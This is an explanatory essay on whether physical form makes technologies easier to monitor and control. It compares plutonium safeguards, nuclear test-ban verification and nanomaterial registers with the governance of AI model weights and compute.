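# Does physical form make a technology easier to monitor and control?

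## What does it mean for a regulator to monitor and control a technology?

Governments regulate many technologies that can do harm on a large scale, including nuclear reactors, industrial chemicals, laboratory pathogens, encryption software and artificial intelligence (AI). Some regulation is national, such as licensing factories or limiting what companies may sell. Some rests on treaties, in which states agree to give up certain weapons and sometimes to admit foreign inspectors. In both cases, the regulator has to find out what people are doing with the technology (monitoring) and be able to stop them (control). Many writers on technology policy think both are easier when the technology is physical. Inspectors can weigh uranium and guards can lock it up, but anyone who has a computer program can send a copy abroad and keep the original.

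### Four tasks

"Monitoring and control" covers at least four tasks. A regulator may want to detect a technology, measure how much of it there is, deny access to people who should not have it, or halt its use. A regulator that can do one of these may not be able to do the others. Every government knows that North Korea has nuclear weapons, but none has been able to remove them. With AI, detecting a model has sometimes been harder than halting its use. The US government typically learned of an advanced model only when its maker announced it, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), until President Biden ordered American developers in October 2023 to report their largest projects (the Trump administration cancelled the order in January 2025). Yet the maker could have switched off a model at any time if it ran only on the maker's own servers.

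An observer detects an activity from a distance by looking for its signature, a trace such as heat, radiation, particles or power use. Verification is the broader task of gathering and judging evidence that a party is keeping a rule, and it usually draws on both detection and measurement. Denying access is easiest at a chokepoint, a step or input with so few suppliers or routes that whoever controls it controls what follows. A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, either agreed or ordered. Other parties have little reason to trust it unless they can detect a breach.

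Most of this gets harder when a technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, or both harmless and harmful ones. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, count almost all technology as dual use to some degree. Their examples include a net for clearing debris out of orbit, which closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites. An observer who sees such a device clearly may still not know whether anyone is breaking a rule.

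### Objects and copies

Physical form might help with all four tasks. An object is in one place at a time, so a guard who has it in a vault knows that nobody else is using it. Making another one takes materials, equipment and labour, and buying those leaves records. Moving it across a border takes a vehicle or a parcel, which a customs officer can open or scan. If the police seize it, the owner no longer has it. Economists describe goods like this as rivalrous (one person's use gets in the way of another's) and excludable (the holder can keep other people out).

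Information lacks most of these properties. Copying it is almost free and leaves the original intact, and deleting the original does not affect the copies. Someone who steals one gold bar from a store of a hundred gets only that bar, and the next stocktake will reveal the loss, whereas someone who copies a file gets all of it and leaves the owner's version unchanged. Owners can keep information secret, sometimes for years, but a single leak can end that protection permanently. Societies then rely on intellectual property law, contracts and criminal law, which regulate what people do but leave the copies in place. These measures work especially badly across borders, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out.

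The contrast between physical and digital technologies is not sharp. Border officers notice an object only if they look and know what to look for. Most physical technologies also depend on designs and know-how, which spread like any other information. Digital technologies also depend on physical hardware, and AI requires a lot of it.

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mainly of weights, a very long list of numbers. To train the model, developers start with weights that give useless output and run huge amounts of text or other data through it, while a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions (of the next word in a sentence, for example) slightly better. This takes so much arithmetic that developers of the leading models spread it over tens of thousands of specialised chips, connected by fast cables inside a data centre. This computing power,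 and the chips that supply it, are usually called compute. When training ends, the developer saves the weights as a file. To run the model, someone loads that file onto chips, which calculate an output for each new input. One running copy needs far fewer chips than training did, perhaps a few dozen by the 2024 estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, though a popular service needs thousands. A "purely digital" technology is therefore one whose product is information, such as a program or a file of weights, even though it needs machines to run.

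### Plutonium, nanotubes and a file of weights

In practice, a regulator may be able to do some of the four tasks but not others. A kilogram of plutonium, a drum of carbon nanotubes and a file of model weights illustrate this. Plutonium is a metal that can fuel a nuclear bomb. Carbon nanotubes are microscopic cylinders of carbon. Manufacturers sell them as a powder or paste, and regulators treat them as a possible danger to the lungs.

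Plutonium is the easiest of the three to detect. A kilogram emits roughly 60,000 neutrons a second, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (2010). It also emits gamma rays, in a pattern of energies unique to each isotope, and it is so dense that it stands out on an X-ray image of a cargo container. Wrapping it in lead to block the gamma rays makes the suspicious patch on the image bigger. Searchers still need to get their equipment close, because radiation thins out as it spreads, some detectors work only at very short range, and a kilogram of plutonium makes a cube less than four centimetres across. Highly enriched uranium, the other main bomb fuel, has a weaker signature, with a kilogram emitting about 3 neutrons a second.

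A sealed drum of carbon nanotubes emits no radiation that would reveal its contents, and from outside it could hold any black powder. Nanotubes are hard to detect even when their dust is already in the air of a workshop. US guidance recommends limiting workers' exposure to 1 microgram per cubic metre of air. But the usual air test also picks up other airborne particles, according to the review *Occupational Exposure to Carbon Nanotubes and Carbon Nanofibres* (2021), and a laboratory needs an electron microscope to be sure which particles it has collected.

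A stored file of weights has no signature. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, says that people can also run a model "without any observable external signature". That seems right for one copy on a handful of chips, but less convincing for a model that serves millions of people from a data centre that uses as much power as a town. Even then, an observer could identify the building from its power use, but not what the chips are calculating.

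Measuring plutonium mostly involves weighing it and keeping records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. It also watches for one-kilogram losses, because a state could divert a significant quantity in a series of small removals. States can also falsify the count, for instance by borrowing material from another plant during an inspection or replacing real fuel with dummy fuel.

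A warehouse scale can weigh a drum of nanotubes, but determining what is in the drum takes more work. Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues (2025), in *25 years of research and regulation*, explain that the measured size of a particle depends on the method and on which dimension the laboratory chooses, so the same powder can count as a nanomaterial by one measure and not by another. They also list tools for quantifying nanomaterials inside complex materials among the areas that still need attention, which means that measurement gets harder once a factory has mixed the powder into something else.

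The file size of the weights is trivial to measure. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each make a file of 140 gigabytes, and the computer displays the figure. But a regulator would want to know how many copies exist, and no instrument can count them.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, and making it takes a reactor and a plant to separate it from the spent fuel, so a government that controls those facilities controls the supply. Carbon nanotubes have no comparable chokepoint. *Industrial Adoption of Carbon Nanotubes* (Goerzen, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) puts world production capacity at more than 5,000 tons a year and lists products from thirteen companies. Makers of electric car batteries now use nanotubes as a standard additive, and many of the founding patents have expired.

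A regulator can still deny access to nanotubes by law. *EPA Issues Final SNUR for Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes (P-22-163)* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) describes a rule that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in July 2026 for one nanotube product. Anyone who wants to make or process the product for a significant new use must give the agency 90 days' notice and may not begin until the agency has reviewed the plan. Significant new uses include any use except as an additive in battery manufacture. The rule is enforceable against companies that operate openly in the United States, but it does not cover other nanotube products or restrict buyers in other countries.

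Control over a model's weights depends on whether the file has left the developer's possession. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers can answer customers' questions without giving them a copy, and access to the weights is then as secure as the developer's computers. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can reliably deny anyone access to these open-weight models after publication.

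Halting use follows a similar pattern. Seizing the plutonium halts its use, because the previous holder has none left and would need a reactor to make more. The seizure has to be quick, since a state with every facility built and tested could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, according to IAEA estimates. A regulator can likewise impound a drum of nanotubes or order a factory to stop, but once the nanotubes are in the batteries of cars on the road, no one will get them back out. Legal duties can lapse even earlier. The eCFR's *§ 721.11644 Multi-walled carbon nanotubes (generic)*, a US rule on another nanotube product, does not apply to material that has completely reacted or cured, as when a resin hardens around it. A developer can stop a model on its own servers by shutting down the service, but if other people have copies of the weights, halting use means finding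 every copy.

So the drum is as physical as the plutonium, but it is closer to the file on several of the tasks. A file that only one company holds is also easier to remove from use than nanotubes that have gone into a million cars. The plutonium example may also exaggerate how much physical form helps, because plutonium is radioactive, scarce, hard to make and frightening to governments, and any of these might explain why controls on it work as well as they do.

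### Three answers

People who have taken up the wider question disagree about how much physical form matters.

Koonin treats physical form as decisive. He argues that nuclear inspection works because inspectors can visit buildings, inventory materials and detect signatures, while AI models are files that anyone can copy in seconds.

Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on other features, mainly how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how much else an inspector would learn while checking. Across twenty-four weapon technologies, they found that states reached almost no arms control agreements where the two uses were hard to tell apart and inspections would reveal a lot of other information. These technologies include drones as well as cyber weapons.

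In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue that governments can regulate a digital technology through its physical inputs, because training an advanced AI system takes tens of thousands of chips that regulators can count and withhold. They concede that this control may weaken as better algorithms and hardware make it cheaper to train a system with any given ability.

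## Why have nuclear materials been easier to track than most things?

Nuclear materials are the best evidence for the view that physical things are easier to control. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards, its system of accounting, inspection and surveillance, in about 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Most of these states have promised under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty never to build nuclear weapons, and must open all their nuclear material to inspection. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) open only selected facilities. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, accept safeguards only on particular items.

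Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives two reasons why inspectors concentrate on nuclear material. Obtaining uranium or plutonium that can explode is the hardest step in making a bomb, harder than designing or assembling one. The material is also rare and radioactive, unlike most physical things.

### From ore to bomb material

Uranium ore must go through several stages of processing before it can be used in a bomb. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A mill turns the ore into a powder called yellowcake, and a conversion plant turns the yellowcake into a gas. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning the gas in thousands of centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238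 outwards.

Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons use about 90%. Getting from reactor fuel to weapons material takes less work than those percentages suggest, because most of the uranium-238 has already been removed. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 4% enrichment there are 24, and at 60% there is less than one, so a plant that has reached 60% has done almost all the work needed to reach 90%. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator connects them and how long they run.

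The other route goes through a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel along with intensely radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant chops up this fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium chemically. Until then, the radiation makes the plutonium hard to steal, because a thief without heavy shielding would receive a lethal dose.

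Unless a state steals or buys finished material, it needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant, so these plants are the chokepoints. Few countries have them, because they are expensive and difficult to build. *Is the IAEA’s Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient* describes the countries that do as "within arm's reach of nuclear weapons".

The IAEA sets its targets according to how far along these routes the material is. It defines a significant quantity for each material and estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. Its timeliness goals specify how soon inspectors should detect a loss. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* (Lyman, 2005) lists those goals, and the other figures below come from the IAEA.

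| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
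| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals roughly follow the conversion times, but at the top of the table the goal is longer than the conversion time. A state that removed plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have the bomb parts ready before the next one. The IAEA may also relax the goals in states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

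### How inspectors check a declared plant

Safeguards start with the state declaring what nuclear material it has and where. It also describes the layout of each plant and the path the material takes through it. For a new plant, it must send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors then check the description against the plant itself, because a pipe missing from the drawings could let material bypass the measuring points.

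The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into accounting zones and records everything that enters or leaves each one. About once a year, the operator also takes a physical inventory, which means measuring all the nuclear material on site. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare the records with each other and with the reports the state has sent to the agency. They also count items, measure their radiation and send small samples to a laboratory.

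Inspectors cannot watch everything all the time, so they leave seals and cameras behind. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container, and an intact one saves the inspectors from measuring the contents again. When a reactor runs for eighteen months straight, for example, they can rely on the seal on its core until the operator next opens the core. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

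Swipe samples can reveal undeclared activity at a nuclear plant even when its material accounts balance. An inspector wipes a cloth over walls and equipment, and a laboratory checks it for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can show how far someone enriched the uranium, and it is very hard to remove every particle from a building.

Inspectors also make some visits at short notice, and they may visit two plants on the same day. This makes it much riskier for one plant to hide missing material by borrowing from the other.

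### The arithmetic of missing plutonium

At the end of each accounting period, the operator works out how much material is missing:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a storage site starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40. It should hold 110 kilograms at the end. If the operator finds only 108, two kilograms are unaccounted for.

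In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, the amount of material unaccounted for should be zero, because people can count the assemblies. In a reprocessing plant, plutonium is in tanks of acid, in waste and on the inside of pipes, so people have to measure it, and every measurement has some error. The IAEA expects the error in a plant's overall balance to be about 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing, and 25% for separate stores of waste.

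Even a 1% error is a lot of plutonium at a large plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. That is one standard deviation, so even if nobody takes anything, the balance will be wrong by more than 80 kilograms in about one year in three.

An inspector has to decide how large a shortfall should raise the alarm. To keep false alarms down to 5%, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 132 kilograms. But if someone takes exactly 132 kilograms, measurement error will push the recorded loss below the threshold half the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher, or about 263 kilograms in total, which is enough for roughly 33 bombs.

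In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar calculation for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan and got 246 kilograms, according to Lyman. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and wants a zero-tolerance policy on diversion, but the IAEA's 2022 glossary still gives the same 1% for reprocessing. That figure comes from operating experience in the 1970s, and a well-run plant may do better. But it would have to do about thirty times better for an annual balance to reveal the loss of one significant quantity.

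More frequent balances help because less plutonium passes through the plant in each period. If the error stayed at 1%, a monthly balance would cover 667 kilograms and could reliably reveal a loss of about 22 kilograms. A weekly balance would cover 154 kilograms and could reveal a loss of about 5 kilograms, which is less than one significant quantity. But a full inventory, including cleaning out the equipment, takes about a week. Operators can instead estimate the material while it is still in the tanks and pipes, a method called near-real-time accountancy, but those estimates add their own errors.

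Weekly balances are also less useful against a slow theft, because someone who took 1 kilogram a week would stay below the weekly threshold. Inspectors could add up the year's results. If the errors were random, they would partly cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of about 11 kilograms, and a loss of 52 kilograms would be obvious. But if the instruments were biased in the same direction every week, the errors would again add up to 80 kilograms.

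Real plants have had trouble with much simpler things. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, so much plutonium powder stuck to the equipment that by 1994 the operator could not account for about 69 kilograms. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed workstations and measure the powder directly. The operator refused until an American campaign group made the shortfall public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, but the shortfall did not fall below 10 kilograms until November 1996.

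In Britain, a pipe at the Thorp reprocessing plant leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The operator took eight months to notice, although officials had described the plant's near-real-time accountancy as "fully operational" four years earlier. The accounting staff still spotted the discrepancy before the safety staff did.

Lyman does not report a theft in any of these cases. A thief who hid a loss inside the measurement error would still have to get the plutonium out of the building, past the cameras and seals. Surveillance can therefore catch some thefts that the accounting misses, although its chance of success is much harder to estimate. Engineers who designed the safeguards at Rokkasho said that "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, the state and the operator was the most important factor. A state that wanted a bomb might not cooperate as Japan does.

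### The plants that nobody declared

Accounting for all the nuclear material at a declared plant does not show whether the state also has a secret one. *Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls*, a set of lecture slides, lists several routes by which states could obtain a bomb. The traditional safeguards system was designed to detect only one of them, the diversion of material from a declared site.

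Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to open up its whole nuclear programme. Thorne (1992), who led one of the inspection teams that then went in, recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the Tuwaitha site.

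The first inspection team arrived in Iraq in May 1991 and found bombed buildings already stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. Veterans of the wartime American bomb project later studied the team's photographs. By then there was also intelligence that Iraq had been enriching uranium in calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with huge magnets. In June, Iraqi officials kept inspectors waiting outside a military camp while a convoy left by the back gate. Two inspectors spotted it from a water tower, and two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment.

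On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment programmes and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. Iraq was expected to have large amounts of highly enriched uranium in the mid-1990s, according to a history by a former inspector on exportcontrols.info. Even the post-war inspectors did not find everything. Iraq released much more information about its centrifuges and weapon design only after a senior official, Hussein Kamel, left the country in August 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

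Iraq's nuclear programme involved buildings, magnets, hundreds of tonnes of material and an industrial-scale power supply. Despite this large physical presence, inspectors who visited the country every six months missed it because their job was to check the declared buildings.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states may choose to sign, and adopted its model text in 1997. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US government laboratory PNNL, traces the protocol to experience in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. A state that accepts it must report more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit other locations at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They also use satellite images and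 tips from national intelligence agencies to decide where to look.

The protocol changes what the IAEA can conclude. According to the disarmament project Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries with the protocol in 2021. It was still looking for undeclared activities in another 60. In 45 countries without the protocol, it could vouch only for the material those states had declared.

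Baker finds no known major failure where the protocol was in force, whereas the older system repeatedly missed secret sites. That is encouraging, but few serious attempts at cheating are known, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee finding every secret plant.

### When inspectors have to leave

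North Korea stopped cooperating after inspectors found signs that it had understated its plutonium work. It had joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in during 1992, declaring that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium. Swipe samples and other measurements indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to examine two sites where it suspected that North Korea was storing waste from this work. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the treaty.

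A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The deal broke down, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. It left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, more than a decade after inspectors had detected its false declaration.

In Iran, the IAEA has lost track of material it had previously measured. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a twelve-day war in June 2025, and as of November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors return to them. The IAEA puts Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to as much as 60% at 440.9 kilograms, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If all of it is at 60%, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should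 check such material every month, but they have been unable to verify it since the bombing.

The IAEA also does not know exactly where one of Iran's declared enrichment plants is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential agency report quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the IAEA about the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

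Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board in November 2026 that there was no technical reason to keep the inspectors out. The IAEA could still carry out inspections, as it continued to do at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

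Iran's uranium emits the same radiation as it did before the war, but a detector in Vienna cannot pick it up from a tunnel in Isfahan. Physics gave inspectors powerful evidence in Iraq and North Korea once they could stand in the right building with a swab or a camera. Whether they could get into the building depended on the government, and in Iraq's case on a lost war. (Several features besides physical form affect whether states agree to let inspectors in.)

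Inspectors can also lose almost all of their access. For four years after inspectors withdrew from Iraq in 1998, the IAEA's only work there was an annual check on uranium it had sealed, according to a statement published by the Acronym Institute. Inspectors could confirm that the sealed uranium was still there, but they could not tell what was happening in the rest of the country.

### Three inspections or seven

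A nuclear explosion is far easier to detect from abroad than a stock of uranium, but access was a problem in monitoring nuclear tests too. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Their experts agreed that they could detect most tests from a distance. An explosion in the air creates sound and radio waves and spreads radioactive debris, and sound from an underwater explosion travels a long way through the sea. But if a bomb explodes deep enough underground to trap the debris, only seismic waves can be detected from a distance.

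These waves are often easy to record but hard to tell apart from an earthquake's. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe the one method the experts accepted in 1958. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every monitoring station, while an earthquake should lift it at some stations and lower it at others. In practice, background noise often hides the first movement.

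The experts proposed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations. They expected it to identify 90% of events equivalent to an explosion of 5 kilotons or more, about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of the rest. But in January 1959 US negotiators said new test data had raised the 5-kiloton limit to about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, estimated that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. The physicist Albert Latter calculated that a tester could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting off the bomb in a huge cavity.

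More doubtful events meant more inspections, and the Soviet Union regarded inspections as spying. It said instruments outside a country's borders were enough (ADST, *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty*, 2016). The United States at first wanted 20 visits a year to Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew that offer, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*.

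The two sides moved closer after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three inspections a year, apparently believing that an American negotiator had suggested between two and four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the negotiator had said between eight and ten. Kennedy offered security precautions for the inspectors' journeys and admitted that he did not fully understand why the visits were so difficult for Khrushchev. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three.

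In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner, the president's science adviser, pointed out that 73% of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, in the far east of the country, where there was little of military importance. He suggested a possible compromise in which the Soviet Union could keep its limit of three inspections for the country as a whole and allow two more in the Kuriles alone. He thought this would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections anywhere in the country, but admitted he did not know whether the Soviet Union wanted a ban at all.

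Nobody could work out from seismology whether the right number of inspections was three or seven. The numbers reflected how much risk of cheating Washington would accept and how many foreign inspectors Moscow would tolerate. Kennedy also needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and Richards and Zavales doubt that a complete test ban would have passed even if the two governments had agreed on a number.

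On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said that he would accept a treaty that left out underground tests. Negotiators finished it less than two weeks after talks opened in Moscow. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no inspection system, so each side would rely on its own instruments. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for anyone to visit Soviet territory. The ban roughly matched what those instruments could detect, although a US panel had warned in 1962 that tests in space would be hard to detect.

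The pessimism about underground tests was mistaken. Seismologists found during the 1960s that earthquakes produce much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than explosions that send equally strong waves through its interior. In one set of American data, the earthquakes' surface waves were on average more than six times larger. Comparing the two types of wave reduced the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that could be mistaken for a 5-kiloton explosion from Romney's hundreds to approximately zero.

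The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, from March 1963, said that advances in seismology already made the American demand for inspections look unwarranted. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, monitoring from outside a country had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. Testing had moved underground by then, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades, or about one a week.

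## Did being physical make nanotechnology easy to regulate?

People use the word "nanotechnology" for two different things. One is a large family of materials, already on sale, with particles so small that their size changes how they behave. The other is a kind of machine that nobody has built, which the American engineer Eric Drexler described in 1986. It would make objects by joining individual atoms under computer control, and could also copy itself.

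Nanomaterials and Drexler's machines are physical, like plutonium, but they lack most of the other features that help nuclear inspectors. Nanomaterials are generally neither radioactive nor scarce. Drexler's machines would run on common materials and multiply, which is also a problem for regulators dealing with germs and computer files.

### When does a powder count as "nano"?

The particles in a nanomaterial usually measure between 1 and 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies*, a 2004 report by the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering for the British government, explained that at the nanoscale a gram of material has far more surface on which to react, and quantum effects can alter its colour or conductivity. Titanium dioxide, ordinarily an opaque white pigment, becomes transparent at that size, which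 is useful in sunscreen.

Chemical law usually identifies a substance by its composition, so it treats the nanoscale form of an existing chemical as the same substance. *No Small Matter!* (2002), a paper from the Canadian campaign organisation ETC Group, describes how a US Food and Drug Administration panel applied this approach to sunscreens containing nanoscale titanium dioxide. The existing rules described titanium dioxide as an opaque sunblock. The panel dropped the word "opaque" and treated the nanoscale form as a grade of the ingredient it had already approved. In 2004, British rules likewise required no extra tests when a company began making an existing chemical as nanoparticles. Two British academies objected that nobody can infer the safety of the small particles from tests on larger ones.

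Defining the material by size causes other problems. French law covers substances deliberately made at the nanoscale in which at least 50% of the particles, by number rather than weight, have at least one dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres.

A powder with equal numbers of grains 50 nanometres and 1,000 nanometres wide is legally a nanomaterial, although a tonne of it contains only about 125 grams of nanoparticles. The large grains are 20 times as wide, so each weighs 8,000 times as much. If the small grains made up 49% of the grains instead of half, the powder would fall outside the definition, but an ordinary scale could not detect the difference.

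Officials also disagree about how to define a nanomaterial. ANSES, the French health and safety agency that runs the country's nanomaterials register, found in 2025 that EU rules on chemicals, cosmetics, biocides and novel foods all use slightly different definitions, even though most derive from the same 2011 recommendation. The same powder could therefore count as a nanomaterial under one law but not another. The European Commission issued a new recommendation in 2022, but France has not adopted it for the register.

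Measurement is especially difficult outside the factory that makes the powder. Like the air test for nanotubes, other air tests can pick up the wrong particles, because city air already contains large numbers of nanoparticles from pollution. The academies recommended that people developing instruments for manufactured nanoparticles work with specialists in vehicle emissions. They also wanted Britain's workplace safety regulator to consider whether exposure limits should be based on the weight of particles or their number. Measuring the particles in a cream or a plastic requires extracting them, or finding them under a microscope, without breaking up clumps or creating new ones.

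### Six billion billion particles under the limit

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires a company to register a substance once it makes or imports at least 1 tonne a year. France's register has a threshold of only 100 grams a year for each substance, but even that amount contains a large number of particles.

Suppose a company imports 99 grams of titanium dioxide a year, as round particles 20 nanometres across:

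**number of particles = total weight ÷ (density × π/6 × diameter³)**

The company does not have to declare the 99 grams of titanium dioxide, even though they contain about 6 × 10¹⁸ particles, or 700 million for every person on Earth. Each particle weighs roughly 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ grams, based on a density of about 4 grams per cubic centimetre. The particles' combined surface area is about 7,400 square metres, slightly more than a football pitch.

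If the grains were 100 times as wide, the same 99 grams would contain a millionth as many particles, with a hundredth of the surface area. The academies thought that the toxicity of nanoparticles was related to their surface area, which a weight threshold does not measure. A company that imported 900 kilograms of the 20-nanometre powder, and no other titanium dioxide, would have about 9,000 times as many particles as in the example but still be below the REACH threshold.

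Having more nanoparticles does not by itself make a product dangerous, since the particles may be harmless or firmly embedded in another material. Regulators have no good way to choose a threshold weight for nanomaterials. The IAEA's threshold for plutonium, 8 kilograms, is roughly the amount needed for a bomb, but no amount of "nanomaterial" corresponds to a known harm, because the term covers thousands of products with different chemistry, shapes and coatings.

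### What companies told the registers

France opened R-Nano, its register of nanomaterials, in 2013. Companies that make, import or distribute nanomaterials must declare each substance, its quantity and its uses every year. Each declaration receives a number, which the supplier passes on to its customers. A distributor can quote that number in its own declaration instead of describing the particles again. In principle, officials can follow a substance from the factory to the last business that uses it.

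The first returns showed that there was a lot to monitor. More than 930 declarants reported about 500,000 tonnes of nanoparticles for 2012, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *1er recensement des nanoparticules*. The number of declarations rose from 3,409 in 2013 to 14,584 in 2015, the National Law Review reported.

France knew roughly how many tonnes of nanomaterial it had, but often had no usable record of the properties that made the material "nano". ANSES's *Nanomaterials*, a review of the register's early years, examined 52,000 declarations from 2013 to 2017. It found that 90% of the data on features such as particle size, surface area and electrical charge were unusable, and that only 10% of declarations gave correct information about uses.

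Part of the problem was the form, which let companies answer "information unavailable". Suppliers' mistakes also spread to their customers, who reused the suppliers' declaration numbers but could see little of the declared information beyond the chemical's name. Foreign suppliers often know the most about the particles, but they are not required to file declarations.

The government removed the "information unavailable" option from some fields in January 2022. Its report on the 2025 declarations, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026), says that judging the effect will take several years of data. The report records no changes to the system since 2022, although ANSES called again in 2025 for better data and an end to the exemptions. The authorities can also order companies to supply data on toxicity and exposure, which would help to show whether the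 particles are dangerous. They have never used this power, for reasons unrelated to the particles' size.

France had even less success monitoring the people who handle these materials. In 2014 the public health agency began a programme to follow workers exposed to titanium dioxide, silica, carbon black and carbon nanotubes. After ten years it had enrolled 630 workers at 26 private sites, according to Santé publique France's *Report on the EpiNano National Program* (2025). The agency has now ended the programme in that form, saying that it had no legal means to make companies take part and that the data were complex to collect.

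French officials can at least visit companies' premises. Géorisques' *Rapport de l'Inspection des installations classées* (2025) records a visit in June 2025 to an ink company's factory near Rouen, to follow up a visit from the previous year about the nanoparticle rules. Being able to make such visits is an advantage of regulating a material that companies make in bulk. But inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, and they still need a laboratory to check what a company says about its particles.

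EU law gives officials less detail than French law about which businesses have which nanomaterials. Since 2020, REACH has required specific information on substances in nanoparticle form, but ANSES points out that the REACH threshold is 10,000 times the French one. Companies also submit registrations jointly, which makes it harder to trace a material to a particular business.

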